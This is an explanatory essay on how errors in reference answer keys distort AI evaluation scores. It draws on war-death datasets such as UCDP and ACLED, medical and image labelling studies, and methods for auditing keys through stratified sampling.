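# Evaluating AI systems when reference answers are least reliable where errors matter most

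## What it means for an answer key to be weakest where it matters

An answer key is a set of recorded answers that evaluators use to score an AI system. The score is the share of the system's answers that match the key. Teachers mark exams this way, and laboratories check new blood tests against established ones. The method works well when the key is right, or when its few mistakes are spread fairly evenly. But in some fields the mistakes are concentrated in the cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as deaths in a war that few journalists reach, or an X-ray that could show early disease or nothing. A score based on such a key can look precise and still mislead about how well the system handles those cases.

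### Agreement and accuracy

The *truth* is the value that the makers of an answer key were trying to record. A *reference answer* is the value they wrote down, and *reference error* is the difference between that value and the truth. *Agreement* is the share of a system's answers that match the reference answers, and *accuracy* is the share that match the truth.

Evaluators can always compute a system's agreement with an answer key, but they usually have to infer its accuracy because the truth is often out of reach. Measurement specialists take this for granted. In its vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) includes a note under *true quantity value* describing one school of thought in which a true value is "unique and, in practice, unknowable". Another school allows for a set of true values, because a definition never settles every detail. A war's death toll has both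 problems, since nobody has counted all the dead and the number depends on whether deaths from hunger are included.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and of healthy people whom a test classifies correctly) for comparisons with the best available method of finding the disease. If a manufacturer compares its test with something weaker, the calculations are the same, but it should call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". This is because two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the new test is not necessarily the wrong one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) applies the same caution to AI. A score of 94% on a test set is informative, but it does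 not mean that the system matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

Agreement and accuracy differ by two amounts that pull in opposite directions:

agreement = accuracy − (share of cases where the system is right and the reference wrong) + (share of cases where both give the same wrong answer)

A system loses points for correct answers that the key lacks and gains points for mistakes that the key also contains. Which effect is larger depends on the kinds of errors in the key.

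### Four kinds of reference error

*Random error* has no consistent direction. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who watches three hours of television a day and, when a survey asks twice, answers two hours and then four. If the question were repeated enough times, the average answer would be close to three.

*Systematic error* goes in the same direction every time. Someone who eats biscuits every day but never records them in a food diary will under-report every day, and a year of entries will not correct this. *Types of Measurement Error*, a primer from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, also uses dietary reports to explain that averaging repeated reports reduces random error but not systematic error. The FDA points out that larger samples do not reduce systematic error either.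 Hiring more people to label data has the same limit. Chew and colleagues split labelling error into parts that come from the item, the annotator's habits and passing noise. Extra annotators can average out the noise, and perhaps the habits if these differ from person to person. But some items are ambiguous enough to lead everyone to the same wrong label, so unanimous agreement does not guarantee that a label is correct.

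*Differential error* is reference error whose size or direction changes with the *factor under study*, the property of a case whose effect someone is testing. Suppose members of a slimming class and a group of non-members all keep food diaries. The members know they ought to be eating less, so they leave more biscuits out of their diaries. The class will seem to work even if nobody has changed their diet.

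A small measurement error can do large damage when it affects only one side of a comparison. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, simulated a trial in which iron supplements raise pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. When the blood test read 5% too high for everyone, the average measured effect rose to 7.2. When it read 5% too high only for the women taking iron, the average was 13.3, because 5% of a typical haemoglobin level is about six grams per litre, nearly as much as the effect itself. With that one-sided error, a supplement that did nothing would still have produced a statistically significant result in 48% of trials.

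A *shared error* is a mistake that both the system and the reference make, so it is scored as correct. Similarly, two watches set by the same slow clock will match each other but show the wrong time.

The same classifier can score above or below its true accuracy, depending on where the reference's errors fall. In one example from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), a yes-or-no classifier is right 80% of the time and the reference is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the two agree when both are right (72% of cases) or both are wrong (2%), so the classifier scores 74%. If the reference is wrong only on cases that the classifier also gets wrong, they agree on those 10% of cases as well as the 80% that the classifier gets right, so it scores 90%. In another example, a classifier no better than a coin toss scores 80% because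 the reference is wrong on 30% of cases and the classifier makes the same errors.

Shared error is likely whenever a system learns from the same source that supplies the key. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, looked for its effects in a small experiment. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The classifier had learned from labels in the public collection that also supplied the key, so a student who accepted one of its misses could be marked correct because the key had the same miss. When scored against those labels, the students improved from 60.4% to 65.3% with the advice. A radiologist and two trainees also graded the images independently. They reclassified five of the key's 25 healthy knees as diseased and none of its diseased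 knees as healthy, and they found 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students improved only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the advice, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits shared error but does not establish it, because dropping nearly half the images makes any effect harder to detect and the three readers often disagreed before they conferred.

### How an average hides the problem

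Suppose an answer key has 1,000 items, of which 900 are routine and 100 are high-stakes, where *stakes* means how much harm a wrong answer on a given case would do. If 2% of the routine reference answers and 30% of the high-stakes ones are wrong, the key has 18 routine errors and 30 high-stakes errors. Its overall error rate is 4.8%, which many evaluators would accept.

If a mistake on a high-stakes item does ten times the harm, each of those items should count ten times. The wrong answers then weigh 18 + 300 = 318 out of 900 + 1,000 = 1,900, so 16.7% of the key is wrong by weight. The factor of ten is a judgement that people will disagree about, but using the plain average also means judging all mistakes to be equally bad.

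Errors in the key also distort scores. A system that answers all 1,000 items correctly scores 95.2% overall and 70% on the high-stakes items. A system that repeats the key, including its mistakes, scores 100% but gets 30 of the 100 high-stakes items wrong. If its developers corrected those 30 answers, its score would drop to 97%.

Real keys can be at least this uneven, though the best measurements concern difficulty rather than harm. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall, but 61% were wrong among the images that all of 66 classifiers failed. Part of this gap comes from how those images were selected, because a classifier that names the object correctly still counts as failing when the label is wrong. Only 11% of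 them were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a builder of hard tests wants. Builders who collect such failures to make a test harder therefore collect bad labels too. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test made this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label.

Text benchmarks have the same problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports the results of checking and revising Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult specialist questions. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the answer had been faulty, so the original scores had considerably understated what the models could do.

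### Death tolls in two groups of wars

When the key is more reliable for some cases than for others, comparisons between groups of cases can fail more badly than overall scores do. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for death tolls in well-covered and thinly covered wars, to see whether it does worse where coverage is thin, and that 10,000 people died in each group of wars.

| | Well-covered wars | Thinly covered wars |
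|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths in the reference | 9,500 (95%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Deaths in the model's answers | 9,000 (90%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Model's error against the reference | 5% too low | 20% too high |
| Model's error against the truth | 10% too low | 40% too low |

The evaluator, who sees only the comparison with the reference, would naturally conclude that the model slightly understates the well-covered wars and exaggerates the others. It actually understates both, and understates the thinly covered wars four times as badly. A plot of the measured errors against coverage therefore slopes the wrong way. If developers try to fix the model by training it to match the reference, its answer for the thinly covered wars falls from 6,000 to 5,000. Its score becomes perfect, but its real error grows from 40% to 50%.

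The reference error here is systematic, because the reference is always too low, and differential, because the shortfall is 5% in one group and 50% in the other. The model also shares much of this error. For the thinly covered wars, both the model and the reference are at least 4,000 deaths short, and comparing them cannot reveal this. The sizes of the errors are made up, but their direction is realistic. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a widely used source of war-death counts, tends to count low.

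Nemkova (2026), *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, describes an evaluation with roughly this problem. It asked two models from 2024 whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the following month. The reference answers came from ACLED, a database of conflict events drawn from news reports, aid groups and governments. Coverage ranged from 0.29 English-language articles per recorded event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, and Nemkova notes that ACLED under-records events where the media have less access. A constant rate of under-recording would cancel out, because the question is about change relative to a baseline, but recording that gets worse as fighting intensifies could hide an escalation. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted escalation in all 210 thinly covered cases and was right in a quarter of them, according to ACLED. Some of the apparent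 false alarms may have been unrecorded escalations, so that figure deserves caution, but errors in the reference cannot explain why the model gave the same prediction every time.

### Why high stakes and weak references go together

Record-keeping tends to be sparse in the places where the most people die. In 2019 civil registries captured 99% of deaths in the World Health Organization's European Region and 15% in its African Region, according to *Assessing the policy utility of routine mortality statistics*, and *Mortality patterns over a 10-year period in Kibera* describes health surveillance as weakest in poor countries and those with the highest mortality. People who do serious harm also have reason to hide it. *The problem of the missing dead* (Dawkins, 2021) draws on interviews with 32 of the journalists, aid workers and human rights advocates behind the data on South Sudan's civil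 war. Dawkins later told Michael Spagat of the organisation Every Casualty Counts that "Violence that is too violent to report goes unreported". Soldiers can close off the site of a massacre or conceal some of the bodies. The people left to ask often have an interest in the answer, and several investigators may telephone the same local official, so that reports which look independent repeat one account. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can make most of its recorded cases wrong. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, and the reference is right for 98% of the sick and 98% of the healthy, then about two thirds of the patients recorded as sick are healthy. Many dangerous cases are also hard to judge, like the borderline knees. An expert may score no better than someone labelling at random where experts disagree about the reference answers, according to *The Illusion of AI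 Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026).

High stakes can also improve a record by attracting attention to it. The Uppsala coders whom Vesco and colleagues questioned believed that they missed a smaller share of the deaths in large events than in small ones. The errors also don't always run in one direction. Dawkins found biases in the South Sudan data that varied in both size and sign.

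## How war death counts are made and where they fall short

Anyone relying on an answer key should first find out how its answers were produced. War deaths are a good case to study because the main datasets' compilers publish their rules, and other researchers have compared the results with fuller records. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden records deadly events in organised violence worldwide, with data going back to 1989. Its counts are an obvious reference for an evaluator who asks an AI system how many people died in a war.

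### From a killing to a number

Suppose gunmen raid a remote village and kill eleven people, one of them a farmer. Outsiders will hear of the farmer's death only if a witness survives, has a working telephone and dares to use it. A cousin calls a radio station in the provincial capital. Reporters there can't reach anyone else in the village, so the station reports that evening that a raid left "many" dead.

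The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes how UCDP's staff look for reports like that bulletin. Every month they search the news archive Factiva for words such as "kill", "dead" and "massacre". They rely most on four international news agencies and on BBC Monitoring, which translates local news. Where these give too little detail, staff add local media, human rights groups, United Nations reports and social media. They don't try to use the same sources everywhere because news coverage varies so much between countries and years.

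A coder who finds the bulletin must decide whether the raid qualifies as an event. UCDP defines an event as the use of armed force by an organised group against another group or against civilians, causing at least one direct death at a specific place and date. So the coder needs to know who the gunmen were. The coder also needs a number of deaths, but the bulletin gives only the word "many". UCDP's conversion table for such words, the "vague number translator", changes "many" to 3, so the dataset records three deaths when eleven people died.

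This rule keeps coders consistent, but it makes their errors systematic, because most entries in the table are near the lowest number the word could mean. "Dozens" becomes 24, "hundreds" becomes 200 and "thousands" becomes 2,000. Users of the public data can't tell whether a 3 stands for "many" or for three bodies, because UCDP doesn't publish its notes on these decisions. Coders can raise the figure later if, say, a truth commission lists the eleven names.

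The staff also search harder for deaths in some conflicts than in others. UCDP treats a conflict as active in any year with at least 25 deaths, and coders look for extra sources when a conflict is a few deaths short of that threshold. A conflict with 22 recorded deaths may therefore get a closer look than one with 10. Weekly meetings, more than 50 automatic tests and a project leader's manual checks catch misplaced villages and inconsistent figures, but they can't detect deaths that no source mentioned.

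### Why the low and high figures are not confidence limits

UCDP gives three figures for each event. The low figure is the most conservative estimate in the sources, the best figure is the one the coder finds most reliable, and the high figure is the highest the coder finds credible. Coders choose the low and high figures by judging UCDP's sources, without estimating how wrong those sources could be. The two figures therefore don't form a confidence interval, though users may read them as one. A confidence interval is constructed to contain the truth a stated share of the time, such as 95%.

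Vesco and colleagues tabulated the three figures coders recorded for each of 293,658 events. In 76% of events, all three are equal because the coder had only one estimate from a trusted source. Equal figures therefore don't mean the count is certain, as a confidence interval of zero width would. The village raid, known from one radio bulletin, would probably be recorded as 3, 3 and 3.

When the figures do differ, the coder is often unsure who did the killing. In 7% of events, the coder had a plausible number but was unsure which conflict it belonged to, had it only from a biased source, or feared counting the same deaths twice. The coder then entered that number as the high figure and 0 as both the low and the best. In another 3%, the coder couldn't tell whether one person had died or had only been injured or captured, and entered 1 as the high figure and 0 as the other two. An evaluator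 who uses the best figure as the reference answer treats all these possible deaths as if they had not happened.

UCDP records a summary event when a report gives one total for several clashes. Suppose it has already recorded a car bomb that killed two people in Banda Aceh, Indonesia, and an army spokesman then announces 29 deaths across the province over five days. The coder subtracts the two deaths already recorded and enters the other 27 as a summary event. Coders do this subtraction separately for the low, best and high figures, which can leave the high figure below the best one, as happens in about 1% of UCDP's events.

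Coders also sort deaths by whether they came from fighting that involves a state, fighting between other groups, or deliberate attacks on civilians. *The uncounted dead* (2025) uses evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia to argue that UCDP records civilians killed by governments as battle-related or incidental deaths rather than as victims of deliberate attacks. Such an error would not change a war's overall total, but it would give the wrong answer to a question about how many civilians the government had targeted.

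### How ACLED counts the same deaths

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), the other main dataset, gives a single figure for each event. ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023) sets out rules that differ from UCDP's, even for the same newspaper article.

| What the report says | UCDP's figure | ACLED's figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Dozens" died | 24 | 12 |
| "Hundreds" died | 200 | 100 |
| People died, but no number | 3 if the report says "many" | 3, or 10 if the toll was probably high |
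| "Casualties" | 2, if the source means deaths | 0 |
| Sources disagree | Low, best and high | The lowest |
| Nobody died | No event | An event with 0 deaths |

A 0 in ACLED can mean that nobody died or that the number of deaths is unknown. If a model answers "about five" for an event recorded as 0, an evaluator who takes the 0 literally will mark the answer wrong without evidence that it is. ACLED calls death counts the most biased and least accurate part of any conflict report, and warns that adding more sources can amplify the biases they share.

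ACLED counts a death only if it resulted directly from a specific incident of political violence. ACLED (2024) also leaves out national totals from hospitals, morgues and statistics offices, because these may mix violent deaths with deaths from hunger or lack of care. In its guide to the Sudan data, ACLED asks readers to treat its count as a conservative minimum. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that violence killed more than 26,000 people in Khartoum state alone in the war's first 14 months, which is more than ACLED had counted for the whole country. The need to tie each death to a reported incident probably explains more of this gap than the exclusion of indirect deaths, to which ACLED attributes most gaps of this kind. Indirect deaths can't explain this one, since the 26,000 are violent deaths.

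ACLED publishes new data every week but keeps adding events to past weeks, so its data for recent weeks are incomplete. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues downloaded the African data every Sunday for eleven months and noted when each event first appeared. More than half of the events appeared within two weeks, but the rest could take months. For the week of 17 June 2024, ACLED had 445 events at the end of June and 870 by late December. Deadlier events appeared sooner, and events in democracies appeared sooner than those in autocracies.

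An evaluator who grades forecasts against a fresh download could therefore mark a correct prediction of escalation as a false alarm, especially in a country with a restricted press. Razakason and colleagues consider the problem negligible once the reporting window has closed, but for some countries that may take a long time. On a single day in January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, over twice the 1,738 events they list for the country in 2023. Evaluators should wait some months before grading where they can, grade every system against the same download and publish the download's date.

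### Missing events and wrong counts

A dataset can omit an event or record it with the wrong number of deaths. The wrong number is the main concern when someone asks a model about one well-known massacre, but both faults matter when someone asks for the toll of a whole war. The two faults can also be hard to tell apart. Reports of mass graves give UCDP some idea of how many people died in the Rwandan genocide, but its coders can't always link those deaths to particular incidents or killers.

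To find missing events, researchers need a second record that doesn't depend on the same reporters. On the site Good Authority, the political scientist Nils Weidmann describes matching UCDP's events in Afghanistan from 2008 and 2009 with a log of "significant activities" kept by US and coalition forces. Only 53% of the events overlapped, according to Vesco and colleagues. Weidmann found that casualty counts were fairly sound for events that had reached the news, but locations were vaguer in remote and dangerous areas. Missing events therefore probably distorted the totals for this war more than errors in the counts of reported events did.

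The military log is also an imperfect record, since soldiers record what they see. A study of Iraq cited by Vesco and colleagues found that military sources recorded mainly the deaths of combatants, while journalists were more likely to report violence against civilians. An event that seems to appear in only one record may also be in the other but unmatched, particularly when one of the two gives only a province as the location.

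Pierskalla and Hollenbach found in 2013 that African areas with mobile phone coverage saw more political violence, and argued that phones helped armed groups to organise. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) used media and military reports to examine this claim. Weidmann objected that phones also help witnesses to reach journalists, so better phone coverage could raise the number of recorded events even if the violence stayed the same. There was room for such an increase in Afghanistan, where international news reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in 2008.

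Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in 2017 with two tests. First, they kept only the deadliest events, reasoning that journalists would hear of large attacks with or without phones, so a link produced only by reporting should disappear. The link between phones and violence remained. They then added invented events to the areas without phone coverage, as if up to 25% of events there had gone unrecorded, and the link still remained. It is hard to say whether 25% is enough. International news missed a far larger share of the insurgents' deadly attacks in Afghanistan, but the dispute is about how much more it misses where there are no phones. In the terms used here, phone coverage is the factor under study and the reference has differential error.

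Croicu and Kreutz (2017) studied the effect of internet access without a second record to compare against. They used the scores that UCDP's coders give each event for how precisely the sources describe it, and found that descriptions were less precise farther from internet access. This method can't measure how many deaths went unrecorded in those places, because only recorded events have scores.

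In Syria, Price and colleagues (2015) found that records were more complete for some places and periods than for others. Human rights groups were more active in areas that one side controlled, so they documented more of the killing there. If monitors have to leave a town, recorded deaths can fall while real deaths rise. This also matters for UCDP, whose latest update for Syria draws on monitors such as the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and Airwars instead of the news agencies.

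Vesco and colleagues also review many smaller studies and report what UCDP's coders have noticed in their work. These sources suggest whether different circumstances raise or lower the recorded death count.

| Circumstance | Likely effect on recorded deaths |
|---|---|
| Mountains, or a place far from towns and internet access | Too low, with vaguer locations |
| Autocratic government or restricted press | Too low |
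| Few deaths in the event | Too low, because journalists often pass over it |
| A politically prominent victim | More likely to be recorded than an unknown one |
| An older conflict | Lower than for a similar recent one |
| A source that says "dozens" | Sometimes too high |

Most of these problems lower the count, but not every study finds a pattern. Urlacher (2009) found no strong link between news coverage and trends in civil war and killings of journalists.

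### What UCDP's coders think they miss

Few wars have a second record as detailed as Afghanistan's. Vesco and colleagues therefore asked the people who compile UCDP's data how far true death tolls might be from the numbers they record. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint; the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the final article in 2026.

The researchers first held a workshop with 15 coders. In May and June 2023, 13 coders each filled in a questionnaire alone. It listed 19 recorded death counts between 0 and 100,000. For each count, the coders moved sliders to show how likely the true number was to lie in each of several ranges, and the researchers rescaled the answers to add up to 100%, which gave what statisticians call binned probabilities. The coders answered separately for good and bad information and for each of the three types of violence. For an event with 13 recorded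 deaths and good information, one coder put 64% on exactly 13, 19% on 14 to 24, 12% on 4 to 12, and the rest on more extreme values.

To cover counts that were not in the questionnaire, the researchers looked for a mathematical curve that resembled the coders' answers. The best fit was a mixture of two parts. With probability *w*, the recorded number is exactly right. Otherwise the true number comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high values. Its position μ and its spread β depend on the recorded number *y*:

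ln(μ + 1) = 0.592 + 0.933 ln(*y* + 1)

ln β = −0.307 + 0.831 ln(*y* + 1)

ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)) = −0.095 − 0.051 ln(*y* + 1)

The mean of a Gumbel distribution is μ + 0.577β, so the expected true number is *wy* + (1 − *w*)(μ + 0.577β). For 100 recorded deaths, *w* is 0.42, μ is 133 and β is 34. These values give a 42% chance that the record is exactly right, a 54% chance that it is too low and a 4% chance that it is too high. The expected number of deaths is 131, with a 10% chance that more than 190 people died.

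| Recorded deaths | Expected true deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | more than double |
| 10 | 15 | 50% higher |
| 100 | 131 | 31% higher |
| 1,000 | 1,165 | 16% higher |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 4% higher |
| 23,000 | 23,000 | none |

Above about 23,000 deaths, the curve implies that UCDP's figures are slightly too high on average, though they could still be far too low in a particular case. *Parametric Mixture Models for Uncertainty Estimation of Fatalities in UCDP Conflict Data* (Randahl, 2024) documents uncertainUCDP, a free software package that does these calculations. The user enters a recorded count and a type of violence, and gets a mean, a median, percentiles or random draws. An evaluator can use the percentiles as a credible range when scoring a model's answer. One function needs checking before use. The manual calls it a distribution function, which would normally give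 the chance of *at most* 150 deaths, but the manual's example uses it for the chance of *at least* 150.

These estimates are the coders' opinions of their own work, though the coders know things that outsiders don't. They told the researchers that they often hear of more deaths than they can document well enough to include, and that the true toll is generally closer to UCDP's high figure than to its best figure. But they train together and discuss hard cases every week, so 13 similar answers from them are weaker evidence than 13 independent ones. Four of the five researchers also work at Uppsala, and one of them, Högbladh, compiles the codebook.

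The preprint's test of the curve has a similar limit, because it measures only whether the coders agree with one another. The researchers left out one coder at a time and checked how well the curve predicted the missing answers. Even by this measure, the fit is loose. For conflicts involving a state, the curve typically put about 31% of the probability in different ranges than the omitted coder did.

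The curve is also poorly supported for small events, which make up much of the data. The only counts between 1 and 47 in the questionnaire were ones that coders use for vague phrases, such as 3 for "many", 13 for "over a dozen" and 24 for "dozens". The coders thought these numbers less likely to be too low, so the researchers adjusted them separately. No coder gave an opinion on an ordinary 10 or 25, so the curve's values for those are interpolated. As a result, the expected toll is 23 for an event with 24 recorded deaths and 35 for an event with 25.

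The most serious problem for evaluators is that the final model does not account for the quality of the information. Vesco and colleagues found that including it improved the fit only slightly, so they left it out to make the model easier to apply. They then estimated total deaths in 2020–2022 for Syria, where the coders considered the information good, and Ethiopia, where they considered it bad. The estimate for Syria was almost 60% above UCDP's count, while the one for Ethiopia was close to it, because Syria's deaths were spread over many small events and a single entry of 75,340 deaths dominated Ethiopia's total. Yet the coders had said in the workshop that UCDP's best figures were almost certainly far too low where information was scarce. Using the model to correct an answer key would therefore raise the reference count for Syria, the better-covered war, and leave Ethiopia's nearly unchanged.

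The range for Syria is also narrower than it should be. The researchers drew a random value for each event separately and added the values, so errors in thousands of small events can cancel out. If the same monitors missed the same kinds of deaths throughout the war, those errors would accumulate instead.

Finally, the estimates cover only events that UCDP recorded. The coders said they had no basis for guessing how many people died in unreported events, so even the upper end of their range could be too low for a whole war. Estimating the deaths in those events takes other data, such as the three overlapping lists of the dead that Dahab matched in *War time mortality in Sudan*.

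### Questions to ask of any reference

An evaluator can investigate any answer key, whether it contains death tolls, diagnoses or exam answers, by asking who made the original observation, who reported it, who turned the report into a recorded answer, and what each of them stood to gain.

UCDP provides some of this information for individual events. For events coded from 2014 onwards, its data include the number of sources and, where the coder could identify it, the original informant, such as "police", "eyewitnesses" or "rebel spokesman". An evaluator can use these fields to pick out deaths that only a warring party reported. Other fields show how precisely the coder knew the place and date, and whether the entry is a summary. Many answer keys have nothing comparable, so the evaluator has to ask the people who made them.

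Warring parties have the most obvious motives to misreport deaths. Radford and colleagues (2023) compared almost 5,000 reports of losses in Ukraine and found that Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30%, and that both sides exaggerated the other's. Motives can also have less predictable effects. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg examine why governments sometimes admit to killing civilians even though they lose support by doing so. They model the choice as a response to possible investigations by independent groups. A government that expects exposure has less reason to hide a killing, so its figures may be more honest where investigators can reach. Human rights groups want international attention for victims, which can lead them to emphasise events with many deaths.

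Högbladh writes that UCDP aims to let researchers compare patterns and trends of violence, not to give the most complete and accurate picture of one conflict at one time. Cautious, uniform rules suit that goal. An evaluator who checks a model's death toll for a single war against UCDP data is using the data for something its compilers did not set out to provide.

It is best to answer these questions and mark the doubtful items before looking at any system's output. An evaluator who has seen the scores will be tempted to doubt only the reference answers that a favoured system failed to match.

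## Checking an answer key for errors before using it

How people made an answer key suggests where its errors are, but not how many there are. To measure how often the key is wrong, an evaluator can audit it by comparing some of its items, the *audit sample*, with better answers that take more work to get. A single error rate for the whole key is rarely enough. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that 10.5% of the labels in a popular collection of 400,000 scanned documents were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

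### Choosing which items to check

The evaluator first divides the items by stakes and by the factor under study. If the key contains death tolls and the factor is media coverage, this gives four groups: high-stakes and routine items about well-covered wars, and high-stakes and routine items about thinly covered ones. The evaluator then draws items at random from each group. Searching for suspicious items finds more errors per hour, but it doesn't show how common errors are.

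The samples should be similar in size even when the groups are not. The 1,000-item key described earlier has 900 routine items and 100 high-stakes ones, so a random sample of 100 would include only about ten high-stakes items. If three of those ten were wrong, the error rate among high-stakes items could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Drawing 50 items from each group still means checking 100 items, but it gives a usable error rate for both groups.

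The evaluator must then weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the key to get the overall rate. If one of the 50 sampled routine items is wrong (2%) and 15 of the 50 sampled high-stakes items are wrong (30%), the rate for the whole key is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Pooling the samples would give 16 errors in 100 items, or 16%, which is more than three times the weighted rate.

### How many items to check

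If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items is wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a check of 50 items finds 15 errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.127, so the estimated error rate is 30%, give or take about 13 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The formula doesn't work when the audit finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a sample with no errors. If 5% of a group's answers were wrong, the chance that 60 random items would all be right is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if an audit of 60 items finds no errors, an error rate above about 5% is implausible. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items audited.

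| Items checked | Errors found | Plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 17% to 43% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |
| 30 | 0 | below 10% |
| 60 | 0 | below 5% |
| 300 | 0 | below 1% |

Comparing error rates between two groups takes more items than measuring the rate in one. If the key is wrong on 10% of 50 items about well-covered wars and 30% of 50 items about thinly covered wars, the difference is 20 percentage points, give or take 15. That is enough to show that the key is worse for thinly covered wars, but not how much worse.

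An evaluator may want to stop checking once the margin is small enough. An ordinary margin becomes unreliable if the evaluator looks at it after every item, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky run. *Confidence sequences* are wider margins that stay valid however often someone looks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests them on news text in which 1.2% of 301,353 word labels are wrong. With two versions of the method, checking typically stopped after 281 and 293 labels, or about one in a thousand.

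### Relabelling without seeing the key

Reviewers relabelling the sample should not see the key or any system's output. They may accept a plausible answer from the key without working through the item, or correct the key towards a model's answer. They should also get written criteria. RVL-CDIP, the document collection that Larson and Leach audited, came without any, so they had to define categories such as "letter" themselves before they could call a label wrong, and their 10.5% figure depends on those definitions.

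Even the form of the question can change the measured error rate. In one of ImageNet's two relabellings, annotators drew a box around every object they noticed, which gave the 11.1% error rate mentioned earlier. In the other, raters accepted or rejected labels that models had suggested, which gave 15.7%. For 14% of the images, the two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right.

The evaluator should decide how to settle disagreements before the work begins. For example, two people could relabel each item independently. If they agree with each other, their answer stands. If they don't, a third person chooses among the competing answers, including the key's, without knowing where each came from. Items the third person can't settle go into a separate group, since some items have no single right answer.

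*From Small to Large* (2026), an evaluation of language models on medical questions, includes an audit of its answer key. The auditor, an AI model (Claude Opus 5.5), answered each of 612 questions before judging the published answer. It didn't see how the other models had answered or whether they had found the question hard. A second reviewer was then told to defend the key, and a complaint stood only if this reviewer also rejected the published answer. Of the auditor's 136 complaints, 125 stood.

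Rechecking only the labels that the first reviewer flagged removes false alarms but can't recover errors that the reviewer missed. Larson and Leach acknowledge this bias in their own audit. Seven student volunteers checked all 400,000 documents over about two years. The project lead then re-examined every label they rejected or doubted, but only some of those they accepted, so the true error rate is probably higher than 10.5%. It is better to send the second reviewer a random share of the accepted labels as well.

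Another safeguard is to hide items with known answers among the rest. When a volunteer checked 400 images from two difficult test sets, Guo mixed in 30 images whose labels were known to be right or wrong, and 20 repeats. Among the known labels, the volunteer rejected no correct ones but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones they judged, or 29%. The volunteer rejected 41% of the labels in one group of test images. If they also missed 29% of the wrong labels there, the true share of wrong labels was 41% ÷ 0.71, or about 57%. Because this estimate relies on only 14 known wrong labels, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. An audit that uses such a correction needs more wrong labels among its known items.

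The volunteer marked more than a quarter of the items as unclear. Leaving these out can make a key look more certain than it is, so Guo also counted all the unclear labels as right and then all as wrong. This gives a range that doesn't depend on guessing.

The margins in the table above cover only sampling error, not reviewers' mistakes. In 2023, Larson and Leach estimated RVL-CDIP's error rate at 8.1% from 1,000 training documents per category. When they later reviewed the whole training set by the same definition of an error, they got 9.0%, a gap about twice the sampling margin. This may be because people who read a whole category notice patterns they would miss in a sample, such as press releases appearing under both "news article" and "presentation". For most keys, though, such a small difference hardly justifies two years of checking.

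### Why hard test items collect wrong labels

A screen that keeps only the items models fail also keeps items with wrong labels. Guo measured this effect by running such screens on ImageNet with 103 classifiers. The 66 used for the main screen were trained on ImageNet's own labels.

The error rate after a screen follows from the rate before it:

share wrong after = share wrong before × (share of wrong labels that survive ÷ share of all labels that survive)

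Annotators reached a clear verdict on 48,912 images, of which 5,410 (11.1%) had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers failed on 1,833 of the images (3.7%), and about 1,118 of those had a wrong label. They therefore all failed on 21% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. The formula gives the share of wrong labels among the images that all the classifiers failed on as 11.1% × (20.7% ÷ 3.75%) = 61%.

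The other 79% of wrongly labelled images dropped out of the hard test because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as the key. On the full test, these shared errors would have raised the classifiers' scores.

Stricter screens leave a higher share of wrong labels among the items they keep. Keeping only the images that a single standard classifier failed on left about a quarter of the set, and 28% of those images had wrong labels. Each time the number of images kept halved, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. Better models also make the problem worse, because they fail on fewer correctly labelled items. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, an early classifier, and 42% of those of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

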